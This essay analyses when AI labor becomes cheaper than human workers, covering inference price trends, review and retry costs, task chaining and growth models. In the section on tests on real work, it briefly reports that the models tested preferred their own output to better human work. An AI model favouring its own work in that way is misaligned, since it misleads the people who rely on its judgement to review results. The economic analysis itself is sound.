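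They assumed hardware costs fall by 30% a year, which means dividing by 1.43. But the Epoch AI estimate they cite is of a 30% annual improvement in performance per dollar, so dividing by 1.3 would be more accurate, and would raise the contribution of algorithms on GPQA Diamond from 3.22-fold to about 3.5-fold. Both figures are much larger than the contribution of hardware. The takeoff model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also uses the 3.22-fold figure, giving it half the weight in its estimate of how fast AI becomes more efficient.

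On Mock AIME, prices fell 11.7-fold for all models but only 4.7-fold for open-weight ones, which suggests that shrinking profit margins also lowered prices. A forecaster shouldn't extend that part of the trend for long, because a company can cut its margin only until it sells at cost. If better algorithms and hardware alone lowered prices 4.6-fold a year, a 100-fold cost gap would take three years to close.

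### Seven percent or forty percent

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used the methods of official price statistics and found that prices fell far more slowly. Zhu estimated a scale of model ability from 4,605 benchmark scores and linked it to 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models.

American statisticians measure software prices by following the same products from month to month. By this matched-model method, AI prices per token fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, and the method doesn't count what customers gain by switching to it.

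Zhu's main index therefore uses a hedonic regression, which estimates how price depends on quality:

> log price = constant + β × ability + effect of the month

The month effects track the price of a constant level of ability. They fell by 0.51 log points a year, so the price fell by 40% a year (e^(−0.51) ≈ 0.60), with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

The average list price rose slightly, by 0.07 log points a year, so the whole decline came from better models. Their average ability grew by about 1.5 standard deviations over the 18 months, and a model one standard deviation better typically cost about 75% more. At that premium, the gain in ability was worth 0.58 log points a year, and subtracting the rise in list price leaves a decline of 0.51 log points a year. If a much better model costs only slightly more, the premium is small and the improvement lowers the index only slightly, even if the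 better model can do jobs that the weaker one cannot.

The decline also came in jumps. Half of it occurred in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

These figures replace the faster declines Zhu reported in the August 2026 version of *The Price of Intelligence*, the paper's first. The declines in that version were 0.73 log points a year after adjusting for quality and 0.10 by the matched-model method. It included August 2026 prices from a different source than the earlier months' prices, and the change of source looked like a fall in price.

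Zhu also withdrew the claim that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use was growing faster than token prices fell. Zhu had applied token counts from a single measurement in July or August 2026 to every earlier month, so they could not show how a model's token use had changed. The revised estimates of the price per task range from a steep fall to a steep rise.

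List prices may also differ from what customers pay. Fortune (2026) reported, based on data from the corporate spending platform Ramp, that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. Some of this 41% drop probably came from businesses shifting to less capable models, which can lower the average even if no model gets cheaper. The share of use going to the most advanced models fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September.

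### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI followed the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu's index weights all listed models equally, but this difference explains only part of the gap. When Zhu tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed level of ability, that price fell by 0.46 or 0.84 log points a year, depending on the level, compared with 2.56 log points for Epoch AI's 13-fold fall.

Token use explains some of the remaining difference between estimates. If newer models write more tokens for each answer, the price per token exaggerates the fall in the cost of work. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their estimate is so much lower than Epoch AI's earlier finding that the price per token for a given level of performance had fallen between 9- and 900-fold a year. If a newer model needs less reasoning to reach the same score, the price per token understates the fall. Roodman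 and Emberson compared different reasoning settings and token budgets, so their estimate includes savings from shorter reasoning, but Zhu's main index does not.

The measured rate also depends on the benchmark and score chosen. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Studies that concentrate on recently reached scores will therefore find faster falls than an index of the whole market. The rate also varies with how heavily the models are used. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu found that prices fell about sevenfold a year (1.94 log points), or about 22-fold (3.07 log points) when the calculation gave more weight to heavily used models. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but it suggests that the models people used most got cheaper at roughly Epoch AI's pace.

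Contamination may cause all of these estimates to overstate how fast prices are falling. If a benchmark's questions appear in a model's training data, the model can score well without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. A small, cheap model that has seen the questions then appears to match a more capable one. Zhu tested nine of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones on the ability scale and found signs consistent with contamination in six.

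Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it lowered the estimated fall in price from 0.51 to 0.34 log points a year with Zhu's main method and from 0.89 to 0.38 with another. The estimate can change while the ranking stays the same because a price index depends on how far apart the models are as well as on their order. If a contaminated benchmark exaggerates the distance between an old model and a new one, the new one appears cheaper for its ability than it is.

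The estimates of 5- to 13-fold are better suited to forecasting a crossing date because they follow the cheapest adequate model and count its tokens, which is closer to what an employer buys. They are most convincing for work that resembles exam questions, with a clear answer and no need for review. There is little evidence for ordinary paid work. Zhu's data include two tests built from such work, but one covers only eleven models and the other only twelve.

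### The date at each rate

Suppose machine labor for some job costs 100 times the human wage today. If the wage stays the same and the price of machine labor falls by a constant factor each year, the time until the two are equal is the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of that factor. If the price falls 13-fold a year, this takes ln(100) ÷ ln(13) = 4.61 ÷ 2.56 = 1.8 years.

| Assumed trend | Annual fall | Years until the cost equals the wage |
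|---|---|---|
| Roodman, cost of a given score | 13-fold | 1.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, fast end | 10-fold | 2.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, slow end | 5-fold | 2.9 |
| Zhu, price per token adjusted for quality | 40% | 9 |
| Epoch AI, GPU prices | 24% | 16 |
| Zhu, price per token of the same models | 7% | 66 |

Zhu's first version would have given 6.3 years instead of 9, and 46 years instead of 66. A forecaster using a matched-model index would expect machines to match the wage in the 2090s, while one using Epoch AI's trend would expect that in 2028. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the scientific software company CatalystNeuro, estimates that a given level of ability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year before, which would close the gap even sooner, in 1.4 years.

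The rate at which prices fall also determines how much errors in current cost estimates matter. A tenfold error in today's machine cost moves the forecast date by 11 months if prices fall 13-fold a year, but by four and a half years at Zhu's adjusted rate. The gap between Ord's $120 an hour for GPT-5 and the 86 cents implied by successful attempts moves the date by more than 17 years at the GPU trend, but by less than two at Epoch AI's rate. If the fast estimates are right, even large errors in current costs change the forecast relatively little, as long as some model can do the job and the trend lasts.

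### The first price of a new ability

All these trends start only after some model can do the work. Until then there is no price to extrapolate, and the falling cost of last year's abilities is little evidence of what the next ability will cost at first. On the three benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen even while the price of each unit of computing falls. In their example, inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, so the record score costs ten times as much as before.

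Suppose an ability first costs 10 times the human wage and its price falls 13-fold a year. It will match the wage after 11 months. If first prices rise as fast as the cost of the best models did, a more advanced ability that appears a year later will start at 30 to 180 times the wage and take between 16 months and two years to match it. The delay between a demonstration and affordable use would then keep growing, as Ord feared. The estimate that the cost of the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year is rough, because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark.

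Spending also contributed more to progress on some benchmarks than on others. Gundlach and colleagues found that on GPQA Diamond, a science test, the best models improved about twice as fast as models did when the cost of running the test was held constant. On the mathematics and software tests, the best models improved only about 14% and 12% faster. An employer with a fixed budget would therefore have missed much of the progress in science but little in mathematics or software.

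The best reply to worries about high initial prices is that those prices have fallen quickly. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of achieving a given score falls 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, and 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, two years later. They suggest that the first company to offer an ability can briefly charge extra, until competitors catch up and the technology improves. Gundlach and colleagues found a similarly rapid fall on Mock AIME, where a 10-cent model did about as well as a $1 model had three months earlier.

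If the rate of decline slows steadily between Roodman and Bye's two figures, the cost of an ability that first appears at 100 times the human wage will fall to that wage in about 1.4 years. An ability that is already two years old and still costs 100 times the wage would take three more years, with its cost falling 4.7-fold a year. A forecaster who applies the 13-fold average to both will predict a date slightly too late for the new ability and more than a year too early for the old one.

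Some initial prices take longer to fall. In early 2026, a forecaster extrapolating from the past year's costs on FrontierMath would have expected prices to stay high, but they fell sharply within months.

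## From cheap tasks to finished work

It is getting cheaper to have a machine answer an exam question or solve a software problem, but these are single tasks, and employers pay wages for whole jobs. Economists usually connect the two by treating a job as a list of tasks. The standard list for the United States is O*NET, the government database that supplied the tasks for the computer vision study by Svanberg and colleagues. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* counts 18,796 tasks across 1,016 occupations in O*NET, or 18.5 per occupation on average. A forecaster can mark the tasks that a machine does more cheaply than a person and add up the wages employers pay for them.

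The sum is right only if the tasks are independent. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual models assume this, and so ignore the order of tasks and how they are grouped into jobs. O*NET does not record the order either.

An insurance clerk might read a claim, phone the customer, decide the payment and write a letter. If a machine writes the letter, the clerk has to tell it what the customer said on the phone, and perhaps that the same customer made a similar claim last year. Whoever is responsible for a wrong payment will also want to read the letter before it goes out. The clerk, who already knows the case, can write the letter in five minutes, while anyone starting from the file would need 20.

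At $60 an hour, 20 minutes of letter writing costs $20, or 200 times as much as a machine that does it for 10 cents, but the employer's gain from using the machine can be less than a dollar. The machine saves the clerk only five minutes, worth $5, before counting the time spent briefing it and reading its letter. If that takes four minutes, worth $4, the employer gains 90 cents after paying for the machine.

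Employers weighed such costs long before AI. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a job that covers more tasks requires more skills and therefore pays more, but splitting the work among more people adds handovers. Many well-paid people do some simple work themselves because handing it over would cost more than it saves.

### The cost of an accepted result

Even a task that stands alone costs more than its tokens. An agent sometimes fails, and somebody has to check its work to find out. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of attempts needed is one divided by that chance. The employer pays for computing and review each time:

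> cost per accepted result = (inference cost + review cost per attempt) ÷ success rate

Suppose a person who costs $60 an hour takes an hour to do a task, and an agent's attempt costs $2. Per attempt, the agent is 30 times cheaper. But if it succeeds half the time and each attempt takes 15 minutes to review at the same hourly rate, an accepted result costs ($2 + $15) ÷ 0.5 = $34, which is more than half the cost of the person. With 30 minutes of review, an accepted result costs $64, more than having the person do the task.

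| Review per attempt | 50% success | 80% success | 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $14 | $9 | $7 |
| 15 minutes | $34 | $21 | $18 |
| 30 minutes | $64 | $40 | $34 |

Cheaper computing barely changes these figures. Free inference would lower the $34 only to $30. In the case with 30 minutes of review and 50% success, free inference would lower the cost to $60, the same as the person's, so cheaper tokens alone would not give the employer a reason to switch. The agent would have to succeed more often or produce work that is quicker to check.

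Rearranging the formula gives the success rate at which the machine becomes cheaper:

> required success rate = inference cost ÷ human cost + review time ÷ human time

In the example this is 2/60 + 15/60, or 28%. With 30 minutes of review it is 53%.

Forecasts of when AI will become cheaper than a person are too early if they leave out review and failed attempts. If an attempt costs $50 in tokens today and a person costs $60, the tokens are already cheaper. But if each attempt needs 15 minutes of review and only half succeed, the price of an attempt has to fall to $15 to match the person's cost. That takes about six months if prices fall 13-fold a year, but more than four years if they fall only as fast as GPU prices.

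### Repeated failures and missed errors

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so an agent is as likely to succeed after a failure as before it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives reason to doubt this. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the remaining third.

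An employer who retried until the agent succeeded would never finish some of these tasks. Suppose the tasks in the $34 example divide into the same thirds, and the agent has even odds on the variable ones. The first attempt still works half the time. After a failure, a second attempt has only a one-in-six chance of working, because most of the failures come from tasks the agent can never do. A second attempt costs $17 and saves an average of $10 of human work, so the employer should try once and then give the task to a person. Since half the tasks will need a person at $60 each, the average cost is $17 plus $30, or $47 per finished task, only 22% less than using a person from the start.

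An employer can recover part of the difference by learning from experience which tasks the agent can do. An employer who knew this in advance would pay $17 for the reliable third, $34 for the variable third and $60 for the rest, an average of $37. In this example, that knowledge saves $10 per task, five times as much as free inference would.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer instead accepts one in ten failed attempts, the cost per accepted result falls from $34 to $31, because careless review lets more work through. But one in eleven accepted results is now wrong. If putting a wrong result right costs more than about $320 on average, the machine is more expensive than the person. (People make errors too, and the cost of theirs belongs on the other side of the comparison.)

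Failures matter more on long tasks. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, combined the cost of retries and oversight with a pattern that Ord had found in METR's data, in which an agent's success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer:

> success rate = 0.5^(task length ÷ half-life)

Stakenborg assumed that the agent's half-life (its 50% time horizon) is five hours, that inference costs about $18 for each hour the task would take a person, and that the person costs $150 an hour. Under these assumptions, an eight-hour task costs $597 with the agent, half of what the person charges. A 16-hour task costs 37% more than the person, and a 40-hour task costs 40 times as much as the person because the agent needs 256 attempts on average. Stakenborg counts the cost of oversight only once per finished task. Reviewing every attempt would raise the cost of the eight-hour task to about $780.

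For long tasks, reliability affects the crossing date much more than price does. Doubling the half-life to ten hours would cut the attempts needed to finish a 40-hour task from 256 to 16, which saves as much as a 16-fold fall in the price of tokens.

But nobody would pay for 256 attempts when they could divide the work into shorter pieces. Stakenborg found that this helps only moderately, reducing the cost of a 24-hour task from 4.3 times the human cost to between one and two times. Her figures imply a better result. Six four-hour pieces at $195 each and five handovers at $15 each come to about $1,245, roughly a third of the $3,600 a person would charge. Dividing the work would have to lose a great deal of context to cancel that saving. Stakenborg revised the model a day later, after a comment from Ord.

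### One rule for compute, retries and review

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, build these costs into a rule for adoption. For a task that takes a person one hour, a firm uses AI if

> cost of compute, including retries + wage × hours of review and correction ≤ wage

Both terms on the left are averages per accepted result. In the $34 example, two attempts use $4 of compute and half an hour of review, so the left side is $4 + $60 × 0.5, and the rule agrees with the formula. Subtracting the review from both sides shows how much the firm can afford to spend on computing:

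> highest affordable compute cost = wage × (1 − hours of review and correction)

Esposito and Zhang set review and correction at 0.2 hours, which would let a firm with a $60-an-hour worker spend up to $48 on compute. Ignoring review would then put the crossing date only one month too early if prices fall 13-fold a year, and less than ten months too early if they follow the GPU trend. But they chose the 0.2 for their simulations and did not measure it. If review and correction took 0.9 hours, the firm could spend only $6 on compute, and the error would grow to 11 months at the 13-fold rate and more than eight years at the GPU trend.

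Review also limits the machine's cost advantage. If a task takes a person an hour and the machine's work needs 12 minutes of human review, using the machine costs at least a fifth as much as paying the person, however cheap computing gets. If the review takes 30 minutes, it costs at least half as much. Higher wages do not remove this limit because they raise the cost of the reviewer too.

Cheaper computing matters more for some tasks, and faster review matters more for others. In Esposito and Zhang's model, tasks differ in how much compute they need, and AI starts with 20% of them. If wages and compute prices stayed the same, making AI 50% more efficient would raise that share to 30%, while halving review time would raise it only to 22.5%. Cheaper computing has the larger effect in this model because compute makes the next tasks too expensive for AI. For tasks where tokens cost only 3% of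 the human price, review and failures make up nearly all of the cost. The rule also leaves out the fixed cost of fitting AI into a workplace.

Esposito and Zhang have the firm choose one method or the other for each task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* instead lets the firm choose how accurate a system to buy, with people doing whatever the system leaves. Good accuracy can be fairly cheap, but the last few percentage points are extremely expensive, so the firm stops when the next improvement would cost more than the labor it saves. Invented figures for work that costs $100,000 a year show the effect:

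| Share of the work automated | AI cost per year | Remaining labor cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 95% | $60,000 | $5,000 | $65,000 |
| 100% | $250,000 | $0 | $250,000 |

A forecaster who compared the $250,000 system with the $100,000 in wages would conclude that automation was years away. But the firm would already be using a $20,000 system and paying for only a fifth of the labor. A forecast that waits for full automation to become cheap therefore puts the first effects on employment too late. Treating the $20,000 system as a replacement for the worker leads to the opposite error, predicting the end of the job too early.

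The model estimates how much labor a given accuracy saves from the uncertainty the system leaves for a person to resolve. An inspector choosing among eight equally likely defects must answer the equivalent of three yes-or-no questions. If the system narrows the choice to two defects, one question remains. The inspector then saves two thirds of the time, assuming time is proportional to uncertainty.

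For single firms, most of the savings from computer vision came from partial automation. The study concludes that combining people and AI will often be the cheapest arrangement permanently. Its results for shared systems make this less certain. When every firm in the economy shares a system's cost, those that adopt it usually automate the large majority of the task. General-purpose models are shared in this way, and the cost of a given benchmark score has been falling quickly. The conclusion is better supported for work where the last errors are hard to remove and have serious consequences if missed.

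### When one step can spoil the product

In some jobs a mostly correct result is worth nothing. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. The economist Michael Kremer modeled such work in 1993 and named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, the chance of a good product is the product of the chances that each step goes right:

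> chance of a good product = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If a product depends on ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, it turns out well 60% of the time. If one of those steps succeeds only half the time, the figure drops to 32%. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor, who also concludes from this model that making one step more reliable raises the value of improving all the others.

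A machine's errors add to its effective cost. Suppose a product worth $1,000 takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and people do each step with 95% reliability. Replacing a person at one step with a machine that is 85% reliable lowers the chance of a good product from 60% to 54%, which costs the firm about $63 per product. Even a free machine would lose the firm money unless the person's work on that step cost more than $63. A forecast that compares only hourly costs would therefore put the switch to machines too early.

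The same logic can also favor the machine. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) consider a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one of them, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. Suppose the worker spends two hours on each of four tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. Automating one task lets the worker spend two hours and 40 minutes on each of the others. The finished product then improves even if the machine does its task only as well as the worker would in 51 minutes, which is less than half as well as the worker did it before.

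Gans and Goldfarb draw three conclusions:

- Automating one task changes the gain from automating others, so a firm cannot decide task by task.
- A firm may have to automate several tasks together or none, even when machines improve gradually.
- Workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks they keep become more valuable.

They therefore expect forecasts that add up the automatable tasks in each job to overstate how many workers AI displaces.

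Adjacent tasks can also save on review. A worker could check each of an AI's steps before the next one starts, or let the AI do several in a row and check only the final output. Demirer and colleagues call the second arrangement a chain. If the chain fails, the worker starts it again:

> cost of a chain = time to prompt the AI and check the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Their example has three steps, with times that can be read as minutes:

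| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check one AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and the AI the third, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4 ÷ 0.9 = 35.4 minutes. Having the AI do all three in a chain takes only 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes, even though the chain succeeds about once in four attempts and includes a step that the person does better. The chain is faster because nobody has to do or check the first step, and either would take 25 minutes.

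The calculation counts only the worker's time and treats computing as free, as it is for an employer with a flat-rate subscription. If the worker costs $60 an hour, the chain would remain cheaper until the computing for each attempt cost about $5. The calculation also assumes, more doubtfully, that four minutes of checking at the end will reveal a mistake in any step. A report can read well and still rest on the wrong data. Demirer and colleagues accept that a longer chain might take longer to check, but note that chaining is still worthwhile as long as the extra checking costs less than doing the added step separately.

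The order of the steps then affects the cost of a job, even when the list of tasks is the same. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the steps alternate, the quickest plan is to do everything by hand, which takes 28 units of time. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, it can do both with one check, and the total falls to about 24.

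Chains also make progress uneven. In a chain of five steps that each take ten minutes by hand and ten minutes to check, raising the AI's success rate per step from 50% to 69% saves no time, because doing the work by hand is still faster. Raising it from 70% to 90% cuts the worker's time from 49 minutes to 17. A forecaster would expect no automation if they extended the first trend, and would overestimate how fast it can continue if they extended the second.

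Demirer and colleagues looked for such chains in records of how people use Anthropic's models, which they matched to O*NET tasks and documented business processes. The steps people gave to AI were next to each other far more often than chance would predict. Similar steps in different workflows were more likely to go to AI when the neighboring steps did. AI also did a smaller share of the work in workflows where the steps suited to it were scattered. These results fit the theory but do not prove it, since neighboring steps may share features that make them suitable for AI. The researchers also had to use a language model to order the tasks in O*NET jobs, although its ordering largely matched documented processes.

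### Tests on real work

METR warns that even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job, for three reasons. The people METR times know little about the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. And most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

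The first reason directly raises the cost ratio. If an employee who knows the project takes half as long as METR's freelancers, an agent that appeared to cost 3% as much as a person actually costs 6% as much. The other two reasons matter more because they lower the success rate and lengthen the review.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standards Epoch AI sets for people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

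Newer models did better in November, but none of the six met the employee standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports an average of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

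AI can score 82% and still have a success rate of zero if no attempt meets the standard. The cost per accepted result is then infinite, however cheap the tokens are. The work may still be useful if a person finishes it. For example, an employee who earns $60 an hour might need an hour to do a task alone. If reviewing a $2 draft takes 15 minutes and correcting it takes another 20, the finished result costs $37 instead of $60. But if finding and fixing the faults takes an hour, it costs $62, which is more than doing the task without the draft. Hong's scores do not include repair times, and they come from one small employer whose research and writing are harder to check than most software.

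Software companies provide better evidence on finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly number of pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code) per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3.

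The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces to reach the company's target for this number. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. He et al. are less sure how much of the increase AI caused. Comparing developers before and after they adopted AI, and with colleagues in the same month, gives an increase by a factor of 1.46, while the full increase was 2.09. The gain was also small and statistically uncertain in code repositories created before 2022, where a developer probably needs more context.

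Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. At Ord's $120 an hour, a developer costs about $19,200 for a 160-hour month, or $906 per pull request at the old pace. At the new pace, the developer and the AI together cost $453 per pull request. The AI was only 4% of that, so making it free would save another $20. If AI caused only the 1.46-fold gain, it cut the cost per pull request by about 28%. Either way, the company saves far less than one would expect from the low price of tokens, because it still pays its developers for the whole month.

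Review did become a bottleneck. The company's number of pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of the company's pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, when it should have risen if human review were the only protection against bad code. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence that review need not fail when AI multiplies the work. It does not rule out slower damage, because counting reversals misses many defects and code that will be hard to maintain later.

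Review has also become less thorough at other companies and for code not written by AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as reviewers had in early 2024, and 46% as many on pull requests without traceable AI use.

Automated review could make the crossing date much earlier. If an AI reviewer costs $1 per attempt and a person spends 15 minutes on only one attempt in four, the cost of the $34 result falls to $13.50, provided the AI reviewer catches the errors that the person no longer looks for. Code is well suited to this because automatic tests can catch many of those errors. Research and writing are more doubtful, since the models in Hong's test preferred their own output to better human work.

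## How the remaining human work limits the gains

AI can make writing code nearly free, but somebody still has to decide what a program should do, check it and release it. Economists call two kinds of work complements if each is worth little without the other. When one gets cheap, the other becomes more valuable, because each hour of it is now combined with more of the cheap kind. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them, yet there are more of them today, because they do much more than read scans.

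Complements matter as much for whole industries and economies as they do within a single job, where Demirer and colleagues studied linked steps. The effect of complements on growth depends on how easily machine work can replace the remaining human work.

### Ten times the machine work

Economists usually describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

> Y = [a · M^ρ + (1 − a) · H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

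Y is output, M is machine work and H is human work. The weight a, between zero and one, sets how important machine work is. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. If σ is 0.5 and machine work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, firms raise the ratio of machine to human work by about 0.5%. The two kinds of work are complements when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

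With equal weights and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the equation becomes

> Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/M + 0.5/H)

Suppose M, H and Y all start at one. Multiplying machine work by ten gives 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5) = 1.82, so output rises by 82%. With unlimited machine work, the first term disappears and output is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so more machine work can at most double output.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the machine work | Output with unlimited machine work |
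|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | unlimited |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | unlimited |

The simple wage comparison belongs in the last row because it treats an hour of machine work as a replacement for an hour of human work, as Hanson's equation does by adding machines to the human workforce. If σ is actually 0.5, a forecaster who makes this assumption will expect output to rise by 450% instead of 82%.

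With σ = 0.5, an extra hour of human work adds 3.3 times as much output after the tenfold increase as it did before, and an extra hour of machine work adds a thirtieth of what it did before.

### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this reasoning to AI. They start from the economist William Baumol's "cost disease", the tendency of costs to rise in work whose productivity hardly improves, such as playing in a string quartet. They argue that an economy's growth may depend more on what is essential and hard to improve than on what the economy does well.

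Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn the argument into a model of the American economy. Production requires every task in a fixed set. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and the firm uses whichever costs less per unit of output, as in Latham-Proença's rule. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.3. Jones and Tonetti call the scarcest tasks weak links, because they limit output however productive the others are. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict when machines will become cheaper than people at each task and still be badly wrong about growth.

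Output barely changes on the crossing date, because a firm that switches when machine and worker cost the same saves nothing that day. The firm gains later, as the machine keeps improving faster than a person would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950, the country would have lost at least 87% of its growth in output per unit of labor and capital.

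The model also gives an upper limit on what automation can add. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and everything else stays the same:

> output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of the economy's spending that went to those tasks beforehand. For software, s is about 2% in the United States. For cognitive work, it is about one third, because labor receives about two thirds of output and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of that pays for cognitive work.

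| Work that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of spending) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive labor (33%) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything (95%) | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, unlimited free cognitive work raises output by 19%. If that happened over 20 years, annual growth would rise by about 0.9 percentage points. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article on the subject, cites the same 19% and forecasts that changes of this size will take a few decades.

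The elasticity also affects when large effects arrive. To double output, machines must take over work worth 80% of spending if σ is 0.3, but only 50% if σ is 0.5 and 21% if it is 0.75. If machines took over work worth another 3% of spending each year, output would double ten years later with a σ of 0.3 than with a σ of 0.5.

The 19% is probably too low even if the elasticity is right, because the formula leaves the replaced workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already doing it, the labor available for that work would double and output would rise by 48%. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the gain might start near 19% and move toward 48%.

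Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 for σ on studies of how easily capital replaces labor. One review of that literature estimates 0.3, and more recent studies estimate 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits because the estimates include firms' ability to automate more tasks when labor gets expensive, whereas σ in the model applies to a fixed division of tasks.

### Slow and fast simulations

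Automation can also speed up research, which leads to better machines and more automation. Jones and Tonetti simulate this feedback at two speeds. In the slower simulation, machines improve as they have in private business since 1950, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the faster one, they improve everywhere as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, or 13% in the updated version that Jones presented in May 2026, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

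The automation rate, which is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, starts at 1.7% in the slower simulation and 4% in the faster one. At a constant 1.7% it would take 41 years to halve the set of human tasks, and at 4% it would take 17. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate measure of how strongly the feedback reinforces itself:

> feedback = (growth in people's own productivity + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

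Growth explodes if the result is above one. In the slower simulation it is (0.5% + 1.7% ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3%, or just under one. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5, with the other numbers unchanged, gives 1.3. The prediction that growth continues its historical pattern without an explosion is therefore sensitive to an elasticity that economists know only roughly.

The automation rate is even less certain. Jones and Tonetti obtained it by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. If the true rate is half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

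### Why cheap work becomes a small part of the economy

When two kinds of work are complements, buyers don't need much more of the kind that gets cheaper, so its price falls faster than its use grows. In the example with σ = 0.5, machine work starts with half of all spending. When its quantity rises tenfold, its price falls to a thirtieth of its original level and its share of spending falls to 9%, with the rest going to human work that hasn't been automated. Another tenfold increase in machine work would raise output by only 9%.

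Jones and Tonetti think this has happened to computers. The share of business income going to owners of computing equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s boom, then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power kept growing enormously. The figures come from a 2024 data release, so they leave out most recent spending on AI data centers.

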